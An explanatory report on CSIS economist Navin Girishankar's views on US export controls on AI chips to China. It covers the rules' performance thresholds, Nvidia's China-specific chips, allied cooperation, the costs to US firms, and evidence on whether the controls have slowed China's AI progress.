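# Navin Girishankar on US export controls on AI chips to China

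## Who Girishankar is and what the chip controls do

Navin Girishankar works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, where he heads the department that covers economic security and technology. He argues that US export controls on AI chips have limited China's access to the chips but have also provoked countermeasures, and that they cannot replace working with allies to out-innovate China. An export control requires a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The chips are processors, most of them designed by the US company Nvidia, that AI developers use by the thousand to train and run their models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

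Girishankar set out this view in *Resolving the Emerging Economic Security Trilemma*, his introduction to the CSIS essay collection *Staying Ahead in the Global Technology Race* (2024). Only two sentences deal directly with chip controls on China. He wrote that the 2022 and 2023 controls "blunted China's access to sensitive AI chips", while Beijing responded with industrial policies to "design out" US controls and with its own restrictions on processed critical minerals. The rest of the essay is about economic security more broadly, including the "trilemma" he sees between restricting technology, funding industry at home and cooperating with other countries. He called out-innovating China "the most critical long-term path". The collection came out on October 29, 2024, five weeks before the large December 2024 rule, so his judgment that controls "blunted" China's access covers only the first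 two rounds.

### Career and texts

According to his CSIS biography, Girishankar worked at the World Bank on public-sector reform and industrial competitiveness, and then at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, where he advised sovereign wealth funds and other large investors. He then served as counselor to the deputy secretary of commerce. There he helped shape the investment framework behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking in the United States, and led commercial initiatives in the Indo-Pacific and Africa. BIS is part of the same department, but the biography lists no export-control duties. His remarks on the chip rules are therefore not an insider's account, since his government experience is in subsidies and commercial diplomacy.

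He has published and broadcast a good deal since, most of it on other subjects. These are the items closest to chips, China and AI competition:

- October 29, 2024: the trilemma essay, which he wrote alone.
- December 8, 2025: "Turning the AI Revolution into Dollar Dominance", a commentary that CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists under his name alone.
- December 30, 2025: "America Needs Economic Warriors", an article in *Foreign Affairs*.
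- January 20, 2026: "Tech Edge", a long report for which CSIS names fourteen authors, Girishankar first.
- March 4, 2026: "Confronting the China Challenge", an episode of *Betting on America*, the podcast he hosts.
- May 20, 2026: two panel discussions with CSIS colleagues on the summit between presidents Trump and Xi, one on trade and one on technology.
- June 22, 2026: CSIS's *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)*, a newsletter he wrote alone. His text is about AI and the middle class and takes no position on chip controls.
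- July 7, 2026: "Export Nation or Ecosystem Power", a report on South Korea's choices in AI.
- August 5, 2026: "The Limits of Control", a newsletter under his name.
- November 13 and December 3, 2026: two further podcast episodes, "AI and Economic Security" and "The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Alliance". His guest on December 3 was David Fogel, an assistant secretary of commerce.

Hosting an episode on a topic suggests that it interests him but doesn't establish what he thinks about it. Similarly, the views in a report with fourteen authors can't be attributed to any one of them. CSIS's detailed accounts of how the rules work come from his colleagues.

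### From named companies to a whole country

Before 2022, Washington restricted China's chip industry mostly company by company. Its main tool was the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign firms and people whose activities it judges contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Anyone sending a listed firm the goods its entry covers needs a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that a listing covers only the parts and subsidiaries of a firm that it names.

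Many of the relevant factories are outside the United States, so the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS used the rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC relied on US machines, so it could no longer make Huawei's chips without a US licence.

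On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip controls from named companies to all of China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for sufficiently advanced chips going to any customer in the country, civilian or military, and BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial. BIS argued that China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry makes it hard to tell who will end up using a product, which weakens any control that depends on identifying the end user.

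The rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions, and had a speed score of at least 4,800. The score was the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and the multiplication puts both on one scale, so 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. BIS included the data-exchange condition because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and those chips have to keep passing results to each other.

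The same rule covered chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a report by one of Girishankar's colleagues, explains that withholding chips from a country does little good if it can buy the machines to make them. BIS also required US citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even if the goods involved were not American. It kept case-by-case review for equipment going to plants in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries.

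### Nvidia's H800 and H20

Nvidia responded by designing around the data-link condition. After BIS controlled its A100 and H100 chips in late 2022, the company made variants for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links. The Congressional Research Service puts the reduced link at 400 gigabytes per second, while CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, gives 300 for the H800. The chip rule required a licence only for chips that met both the speed and data-link conditions. Both figures are under 600, so the H800 could go to China without a licence under that rule, however fast it was.

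It kept the H100's computing speed for AI work, which Nvidia rates at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a score of roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

BIS closed this route a year later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the data-link condition, kept the figure of 4,800, and gave the speed score a name and a cleaner formula:

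Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is one multiplication followed by one addition. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers' datasheets count each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the datasheet. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Exporters are not allowed to use the inflated speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros.

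BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. (Only silicon from modern manufacturing processes, those with non-planar transistors, counts towards the area.) The purpose was to stop buyers from getting the same power out of a larger number of smaller chips. The two measures combine as follows:

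| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip that fits any row is controlled. Exporters of upper-tier data-centre chips to China faced a presumption of denial. Exporters of lower-tier data-centre chips could instead notify BIS in advance and wait 25 days for it to approve or object. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, stayed outside the entry if they scored below 4,800.

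A speed score of 4,800 is still enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls, as the Bureau of Industry and Security stated in its summary of the rule, while a score of 1,600 matters only in combination with density. *Where the Chips Fall* is therefore not quite accurate in describing the change as a cut in the speed threshold from 4,800 to 1,600.

The H800 fails the new test on the first row because its score of about 15,800 is far above 4,800. Its slow data link no longer matters, and there is no need to calculate its density.

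In November 2023 Nvidia announced the H20, a replacement for the Chinese market. It is an H100 with fewer working cores, and its published speed is 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368. It uses the H100's silicon, which measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. The chip is outside the upper tier because its score is below 4,800 and its density is below 5.92. It is outside the third row because its score is just over 1 percent below the 2,400 threshold, and outside the fourth because its density is below 3.2.

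The H20's large area helped keep it out of the lower tier. If Nvidia had delivered the same speed on a chip of 740 square millimetres or less, the density would have reached 3.2 and the H20 would have fallen in that tier. Switching off cores on a big chip lowers its score without changing its area, so its density falls too. Neither measure accounts for memory, and the H20 came with fast memory that suits it to running finished models rather than training new ones.

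In the 2023 rule, BIS also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, mostly to stop chips from reaching China through them, though it would normally approve applications for most of these countries. The rule also covered sales anywhere in the world to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

### December 2024: memory, machines and 140 names

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed next to the processor, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. Every advanced AI chip uses it. Until December 2024, Chinese firms could buy it in bulk, and Huawei got the memory for its AI chips mainly from Samsung of South Korea.

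On December 2, 2024, BIS restricted sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory to all of China. The limit is again based on density, measured in gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre. According to the December 2024 CSIS report, the effective cut-off is 3.3, so China can buy nothing newer than the generation introduced in 2016, and can buy that only under tight conditions on who uses it and for what. Two of the three companies that dominate the market, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. BIS applied the restriction to them through the foreign direct product rule, because both manufacture with US machines.

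BIS also expanded the equipment controls to cover tools for making high-bandwidth memory and tools that can produce both old and advanced chips. It added the second group to restrict multipatterning, a technique in which a manufacturer splits a fine pattern into several coarser exposures. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had used multipatterning to make advanced chips without the most advanced lithography machines.

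The foreign direct product rule could now also apply to a chipmaking machine built anywhere if the machine contained even one chip made with US equipment, as nearly all such machines do. BIS exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, chiefly Japan and the Netherlands, but South Korea did not qualify.

Finally, BIS added 140 names to the Entity List. The Congressional Research Service describes all of them as Chinese, but the CSIS report counts Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean entities among them.

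### Main changes since January 2025

Washington has since both tightened and loosened the rules, partly because it began to bargain with them. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, also by colleagues of Girishankar, observes that governments now negotiate export controls as part of trade deals. The list below mostly follows the Congressional Research Service for events up to September 2025.

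- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three groups and capped the computing power most of them could buy. The Trump administration rescinded it within months.
- April 2025: BIS required a licence for the H20.
- July 2025: BIS lifted a recent licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms.
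- August 2025: BIS approved sales of the H20 and of a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.
- September 2025: BIS added 23 Chinese entities to the Entity List, after 42 in March. At the end of the month it extended the list's restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones, then in November suspended that extension for a year.
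- January 2026: new licensing terms reopened a path to China for Nvidia's H200, a chip far above the 2023 thresholds, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) records.
- April 2026: the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).
- June 2026: the Commerce Department issued guidance that the chip rules cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to the blog Smart AI Trends (2026), which credits Al Jazeera with the news. The blog presents this as the closing of a loophole, but the 2023 rule already covered such buyers, so the guidance looks more like a reminder.
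- August 2026: ICAS (2026), a research institute on US–China relations, judged that the two governments' pause on new export controls, in place since mid-October 2025, was crumbling. BIS itself was still largely holding back. The new restrictions were coming from the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, which had acted against imports of Chinese drones, routers and power inverters.

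## The trade-off between controls, subsidies and alliances

Girishankar treats export controls as one part of a wider policy, and his October 2024 essay for CSIS is mostly about how the parts interfere with each other. He sorts US economic security measures into three groups. Protect measures (export controls, sanctions, investment screening and strategic tariffs) keep technology from rivals and shield domestic markets. Promote measures build up domestic industry, chiefly through the CHIPS Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that supports clean energy. Partner measures are agreements with other countries on supply chains, energy and technology.

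He credits the first two groups with early results. Companies had committed over $900 billion to chips, clean power and other strategic sectors in four years, and controls had made it harder for China and Russia to get technology with military uses. Partnering had gone worse. Japan, South Korea and the European Union feared a subsidy race that would hurt their own industries. New US agreements such as the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework gave partners little finance and no better access to the US market, though they wanted both.

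From this he draws a trilemma in which policymakers can pursue any two groups of measures, "but not without sacrificing the third". His example is a government that subsidises its own industry and restricts sensitive technology, and so gives up deep integration with its supply-chain partners. He doesn't work through the other two pairs, but the same logic suggests that a government that wanted controls and close partners would have to make up for the partners' lost Chinese sales, perhaps by sharing subsidies or orders it would rather keep at home. One that wanted subsidies and close partners would probably have to loosen the controls.

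He adds that this is "not quite an impossible trinity". In economics, the phrase means that a government can't fix its exchange rate, let money cross its borders freely and set its own interest rates all at once. If it holds interest rates below those abroad, investors move their money out until the government raises rates, blocks the outflow or abandons the fixed exchange rate. No similarly automatic process makes a country lose its allies when it combines subsidies with controls. "Sacrificing" therefore has to mean losing some cooperation, and the useful question is how much cooperation the country would lose.

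### Chipmaking equipment as a test

Girishankar doesn't apply the trilemma to chipmaking equipment in any detail, but the equipment is a good test of it because it involves all three groups of measures. The United States bars sales of advanced machines to China and subsidises chip factories at home. It also needs Japan and the Netherlands to give up sales, since a Chinese manufacturer that can't buy an American machine can often look for a Japanese or Dutch one.

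Japan and the Netherlands cooperated with US export controls, although a strict reading of the trilemma implies that they should have refused. The CHIPS Act became law in August 2022, Japan's equipment controls took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch ones followed that September. Washington was therefore subsidising its chip industry, restricting exports and cooperating with allies at the same time. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) credits US and allied controls with keeping high-end chipmaking equipment out of China.

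But the cooperation was partial. According to GuruFocus' *U.S. Eyes New Chip Export Limits After $38 Billion China Sales Surge*, the House Select Committee on China found that differences between US, Dutch and Japanese rules let non-US companies sell Chinese firms high-end tools that American companies could not supply. The committee looked at five large toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Their combined sales to China reached $38 billion in 2024, up 66 percent from 2022.

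The same is true of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. According to Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft*, Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled in 2023 and again in 2024. Chinese buyers were probably stockpiling ahead of tighter rules, so the growth overstates what they can expect to buy in future. ASML and Tokyo Electron still service machines inside Chinese factories. Chiu (2026) points out in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that US companies do too, so the allies' controls aren't the only ones with gaps.

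This is consistent with the trade-off being a matter of degree. The allies also imposed controls, but looser ones, and part of the cost fell on US toolmakers, which lost sales to allied competitors.

It is less clear that US subsidies contributed much, because the allies had strong reasons to hold back anyway. ASML earned 27 percent of its 2025 revenue in China and only about 16 percent in the United States, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a report on transatlantic export controls. The Dutch government would have hesitated to restrict sales to China even without the CHIPS Act. The Act also gave large grants to foreign companies, including TSMC and Samsung, which reduces the conflict between promoting and partnering. The equipment case is therefore good evidence that controls strain alliances, but only weak evidence for a trilemma.

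The allies face legal limits too. CSIS explains that Japan and the Netherlands would need extensive work by their legislatures to join a small group of countries controlling deep ultraviolet lithography, the older generation of machines that China still buys. Their governments may also resist controls that the US Congress imposes on them instead of negotiating. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would do roughly that, using the foreign direct product rule to make allies align their restrictions with American ones.

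US pressure has already harmed allies. In September 2025, pressure over a new US rule on firms at least half owned by listed ones contributed to the Dutch government's decision to take back control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico. Nexperia makes older, simpler chips, not the AI processors that the controls mainly target.

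Girishankar's argument depends on coercion being a poor substitute for incentives. If Washington could simply force its partners to cooperate, it wouldn't have to choose between controls, subsidies and alliances. Japan is a hard case for the argument because in 2024 Girishankar described partners who wanted finance from Washington, and two years later Japan was financing Washington's industrial policy. Okasaka and Kihara (2026), in *As Japan pursues a chip-industry reboot, it's being pressed to build America's*, report that Japan will put up to $21 billion into two chip factories in New York state. The money comes out of a $550 billion investment pledge that Japan made in return for lower tariffs, and the US president picks the projects.

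That looks like promoting and partnering at once, with the partner paying. Japan also benefits, since Tokyo Electron will sell equipment to the factories, and the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, says that investing in the United States is compatible with investing at home. But a Japanese government source told Okasaka and Kihara that the investment was "essentially about buying time", and a professor at Waseda University said Japan would have to regard it as a tax. A partner that sees cooperation this way may well try to depend less on the United States. If Japan does, the trilemma will have taken effect later than a strict version predicts. If Japan instead keeps paying and keeps its controls in place, Girishankar's claim will be hard to defend.

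### What the controls cost US firms

In the essay, Girishankar doesn't estimate the costs to US firms. He mentions Beijing's efforts to "design out" US technology, which implies lost customers, but doesn't say how many or what they were worth.

The best-known early study is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in April 2024. They tracked the business relationships, share prices and finances of US companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and borrowing from banks also fell. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, which draws on the study, highlights that US suppliers also pulled back from Chinese firms that were not under controls, apparently because they feared future restrictions, and that they formed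 no new relationships with firms in allied countries to make up for the lost business.

The second finding bears on the trilemma because new business with allies is the most obvious way for partnering to offset the cost of protecting, and that business didn't materialize. However, the $130 billion measures how investors reacted to the controls rather than the revenue companies went on to lose, and the study predates the AI boom's largest gains.

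Nvidia's accounts give a more direct measure. After BIS required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supply commitments. It also said it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and would lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one. The charge and the lost sales overlap because Nvidia had expected to sell many of the chips it wrote off, so adding all three figures would overstate the damage. Nvidia forecast revenue of $45 billion for the next quarter, so the lost $8 billion was about 15 percent of what it would otherwise have expected.

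Nvidia has since grown so much that the same loss would matter far less. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, double the figure a year earlier. Losing $8 billion would now be about 7 percent of a quarter's revenue. Nvidia might have sold even more with full access to China, but it's hard to argue that the lost revenue has left the company short of money for research.

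Toolmakers look more exposed, because China supplied nearly 39 percent of the five companies' revenue in the House committee's figures and they have no comparable boom in sales elsewhere to offset a loss. Their losses so far have been modest. Applied Materials expected the rule on majority-owned firms to cost it about $600 million in fiscal 2026, according to DQIndia's *China turns U.S. sanctions into an equipment boom*. That is around 2 percent of its annual revenue, and BIS then suspended the rule. The larger danger is a future cut-off that applies to US toolmakers but not to their foreign rivals.

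*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, models a hypothetical cut-off of US chip companies from the Chinese market. It divides their lost sales among other countries in proportion to existing market shares. If US firms held half the world market for some chip, South Korean firms 30 percent and Japanese firms 20 percent, South Korea would pick up 60 percent of the lost sales and Japan 40 percent. ITIF then assumes that US companies cut research spending as their revenue falls. The model leaves out the foreign direct product rule, so foreign rivals are free to fill the gap. If allies cooperated, or were compelled to, the result would change a good deal, which suggests that partnering affects the cost of protecting as well as its success.

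CSIS researchers disagree about how far this is already happening to toolmakers. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that US restrictions have pushed Chinese factories towards Chinese and third-country suppliers, taking revenue and research money away from American ones. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* replies that Beijing was funding domestic toolmakers well before the controls. One of them, Naura, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. If so, US companies would have lost some of these customers even without the controls.

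Research spending also depends on companies' expected sales. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) argue in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that the current controls weaken US firms' incentive to invest while key technology still leaks to China. Girishankar's colleague Charles Wessner (2026) takes a milder view in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting US leadership. He wants targeted restrictions alongside sustained investment in innovation. This is close to Girishankar's 2024 position, though Wessner pays more attention to the controls' drawbacks.

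### His position since 2025

At the start of 2025, in the first issue of his CSIS newsletter, *The Economic Security Spotlight*, Girishankar asked whether the incoming Trump administration would keep using export controls, especially on AI, and how allies would respond, without taking a position himself. In February, in *The Policy and Public Sector Reform Blitz Continues*, he expected the administration's policies to have second- and third-order effects, and said his team was studying how allies and adversaries were positioning themselves. In March, in *We're In Transition, but To What?*, he wrote that the team was also following nearer-term opportunities and risks, including a possible Trump–Xi deal and a US-brokered ceasefire in Ukraine.

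He then focused mainly on tariffs. In April, after the White House announced tariffs on most of the world, he told reporters that they would weaken the United States in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. "You can't fight a trade war and then expect to win the tech war", he said, according to MeriTalk. The 2024 essay had treated tariffs as one of several "protect" measures, but he now treated them as the one that did the most harm to the others.

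Girishankar's most detailed statement of the year appeared on May 14, 2025, in CSIS's *From Tariffs to Tech Power*. He noted that Japan and Europe were wary of Washington's inconsistency in keeping its car tariffs while calling for allied unity against China. He predicted that Beijing would use tariff talks to seek concessions on export controls. But he recommended that US negotiators use the controls too, along with tariffs, investment screening and commercial diplomacy, to secure everything the country needs for AI, from chips to critical minerals.

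This is hard to reconcile with the trilemma, because the Netherlands has less reason to give up sales for the sake of US controls if Washington might trade those controls away for minerals. Some of his colleagues object to the practice itself. CSIS's report on the export control arms race criticises the United States and China for using controls merely as bargaining chips in 2025. Girishankar doesn't address either problem in the May text.

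By early 2026 he had moved towards incentives. In CSIS's *The Limits of Coercion*, written after the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs on February 20, he argued that threats were backfiring on both Washington and Beijing. Countries from Canada to South Korea were diversifying their supply chains and signing other trade agreements. He praised Pax Silica, a US-led semiconductor alliance, and said the United States would have to offer partners incentives "beyond tariff concessions". This broadens his 2024 complaint about market access and finance. His diagnosis has hardly changed, but he now blames Washington's choice to coerce its partners more than he did, and a built-in conflict between policies less. He still doesn't estimate how much a sufficient offer would cost, or how much the chip controls cost US firms.

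His most recent contribution is CSIS's podcast episode *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Alliance*, released on December 3, 2026. His guest, David Fogel, heads the US and Foreign Commercial Service, which promotes American exports rather than controls them. The guest and topic fit Girishankar's interest in partnering, but they aren't evidence of a new position on whether Japan should restrict more sales to China or what it should get in return.

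## Whether the controls work and how China has responded

Girishankar wrote for CSIS in 2024 that the first two rounds of controls had "blunted" China's access to AI chips. He didn't say that Chinese AI models were worse as a result, or that China's chip industry had slowed. He weighed the reduced access against three Chinese responses: designing out US technology, circumventing the rules and restricting processed critical minerals.

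Girishankar made a similar point about Russia. Controls "degraded Putin's war machine in the early days", but Russia then got goods through third countries and relied on Chinese chips. He seems to expect controls to work at first and weaken as the target adapts. If so, the lasting effect of the controls on China depends heavily on how far each Chinese response can go.

### What each response can offset

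Designing out means replacing American parts and tools until a US licence is no longer needed. It has gone furthest in consumer electronics. Huawei's Pura 70 phones contain 33 components from Chinese suppliers and only 5 from elsewhere, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, an April 2025 CSIS paper by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell. Designing out is harder in AI because a developer needs many thousands of good processors, rather than the one in a phone, and China struggles to make advanced chips in volume.

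SMIC can make advanced chips without the best lithography machines, but doing so is expensive. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* puts the cost of its 5-nanometre-class process at 40 to 50 percent above that of TSMC's equivalent. SMIC's yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work, is reportedly about a third of TSMC's. For chips of the same size, SMIC therefore needs about three times as many wafers, and three times the machine time, to produce the same number of working chips. So the equipment controls also limit how many AI chips China can make.

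Circumventing the controls is quicker than designing out US technology, but harder to repeat. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to order 2 million chiplets from TSMC for its Ascend 910 AI processors, and TSMC stopped production when it discovered the fraud. A chiplet is a piece of silicon that a manufacturer packages with others to form one processor. The newer Ascend 910C uses two, so the order was enough for up to a million processors. Some of the chips that look like evidence of designing out therefore came from Taiwan. Chinese firms also get access to chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad.

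Mineral restrictions let China retaliate against American controls, since it processes about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, but they don't give it any computing power. In July 2025, Washington gave up its licence requirement on chip-design software in return for rare earth magnets. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that the mineral controls "spooked" the Trump administration into a technology détente that may sacrifice long-term advantage for short-term stability. After the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* noted that the United States had eased some chip controls while China had suspended its mineral controls until November.

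Beijing also kept other measures ready. In August it responded to new US restrictions with targeted measures that it could adjust as talks continued, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). But this leverage can only get China the chips that Washington is willing to sell, and each use of it gives other countries a reason to build their own processing plants.

Girishankar's 2024 list omits a response that now looks at least as important, which is getting more out of the available chips.

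### What *Tech Edge* adds

That response does appear in CSIS's *Tech Edge* (2026), the January report that Girishankar wrote with thirteen colleagues. *Tech Edge* says China made AI progress in 2025 "under chip constraints". Chinese developers partly offset their lack of computing power with talent and more efficient algorithms, which get the same result from fewer calculations. The report also puts the US share of the AI chip market at 90 percent and counts 40 notable AI models from the United States and 15 from China.

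These two figures are weak evidence of whether the controls work. The 90 percent is a share of sales, and that share would probably rise if Washington let Nvidia sell freely to China. The number of notable models depends on money and researchers as well as chips.

The authors' main argument is that the United States needs strength across many technologies, which they call "technological dexterity". They sort technologies into four types:

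- Stack technologies, such as AI and advanced chips.
- Precision technologies, such as jet engines and lithography machines.
- Production technologies, such as high-end machine tools.
- Base technologies, such as rare earths, batteries and steel.

Strength in one type of technology supports the others. A country that designs the best chips but depends on a rival for processed minerals can lose its advantage if the rival cuts off supply. The authors therefore want CHIPS Act science funding to fill gaps in base and production technologies, and they propose a joint investment fund with allies. They write that export controls and tariffs "cannot substitute for building domestic and allied capacity".

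The report supports export controls, but in a secondary role. Girishankar and his co-authors complain that the controls came too slowly: "Strategic leads eroded faster than export controls could adapt." Their examples are US cloud companies that trained Chinese models now used in military surveillance, and equipment sales that sped up Chinese chipmaking. They also recommend targeted export controls for precision technologies. Their strongest support is for restricting the kind of machine that China finds hardest to replace.

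### Less computing power

The controls could work by limiting China's computing power, weakening its AI models or slowing its chipmaking. The evidence is strongest for computing power.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, is deliberately generous to Huawei. It assumes the company makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's output would equal only about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage falls despite the fivefold rise in Huawei's output because Nvidia's output grows faster.

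In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith gave a lower estimate for 2026. He put Huawei's output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or roughly 1 to 2 percent of the about 6.89 million on the US side. He added that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint.

These figures compare what the two sides make, but Chinese firms can use much more computing power than China produces. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with what Chinese firms can get, including from abroad. If Washington takes a softer line, Rhodium expects the US lead to peak at seven times in 2027, while the production figures imply a lead of 25 times or more. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since Rhodium's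 covers total installed capacity and the other covers a year's output, but foreign supply probably explains much of the difference.

"Blunted" is a fair word for the controls' effect. China has far less computing power than the United States, and its own companies complain about it, but the controls have not cut China off. They also explain only part of the gap, since American spending would have opened up some of it anyway. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy in which the United States also builds up its own computing power through industrial policy and partnerships.

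### Weaker models

The effect on models is much harder to see. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026), Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues rated a group of countries they call the "G7+" as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, but at parity with China in AI models. In CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, Girishankar's colleagues put the US lead in frontier models at "mere months".

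Machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He based this on benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi was the strongest open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run.

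Because of distillation, a three-month lag doesn't necessarily mean that chips hardly matter. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The leading company has already paid for the experiments that made those answers possible, and copying them takes much less computing power. The lag may therefore partly measure how quickly Chinese companies can learn from a new American release, and it doesn't show that they could have built a comparable model first.

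People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation contributes to the narrowing gap. Reuters cited a US official in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) as saying that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, because the developer needs access to the American model, not to the chips used to train it.

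Rented computing power creates a different problem. If a Chinese company trains a good model on Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre, that shows a gap in the rules, not that the company could have managed without advanced chips. The Commerce Department didn't restrict this kind of access until November 2026 (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, so Raschka's estimate can't reflect the new rule. A growing lag over the next year would be better evidence that chips matter, provided that distillation doesn't change much at the same time.

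Benchmarks also don't measure everything computing power is used for. A company with few chips may be able to train one good model but then struggle to serve it to many users or run enough experiments for the next one. The controls probably account for some of the lag, but nobody knows how far ahead or behind Chinese models would be without them.

### Slower chipmaking

It is difficult to judge the controls by China's progress in chipmaking because Beijing was already trying to become self-sufficient. The Asia Society says this effort began in 2014 and that China has since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, some of which was lost to waste and fraud. Slow progress may be due to bad spending as well as to US controls, and fast progress isn't necessarily a reaction to them.

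Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell give several examples of fast progress in China. ChangXin Memory Technologies helped raise China's share of the world memory market from almost nothing to 5 percent in five years. Chinese researchers publish twice as many papers on chip design and production as Americans do. A team at Peking University announced a transistor made from new materials that it said could run 40 percent faster than TSMC's 3-nanometre devices while using 10 percent less energy.

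Most of this is weak evidence about AI chips. ChangXin's share is of the whole memory market, but AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is harder to make. A fast transistor in a laboratory also doesn't show that a factory can put billions of them on a chip and get most of the chips to work. SMIC's low yields are more informative because they come from actual production, and they suggest that the equipment controls still hold the company back.

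Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell accept part of this. They note that controls on chipmaking machines could work because the machines are heavy, come in small lots and are hard to transport, install and maintain. Manufacturers make chips by the million, however, and smugglers can hide them easily. The controls have probably slowed China's production of advanced chips while also leading Beijing to put more effort into it. It is too early to say which effect will be larger by 2030.

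### The H200 as a test

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, argues that refusing to sell chips to China only speeds up its search for replacements. If he is right, selling chips should slow that search. President Trump tested the idea in December 2025, when he signalled that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, BIS moved applications to export the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review on January 13, 2026. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, so its total processing performance is also about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20.

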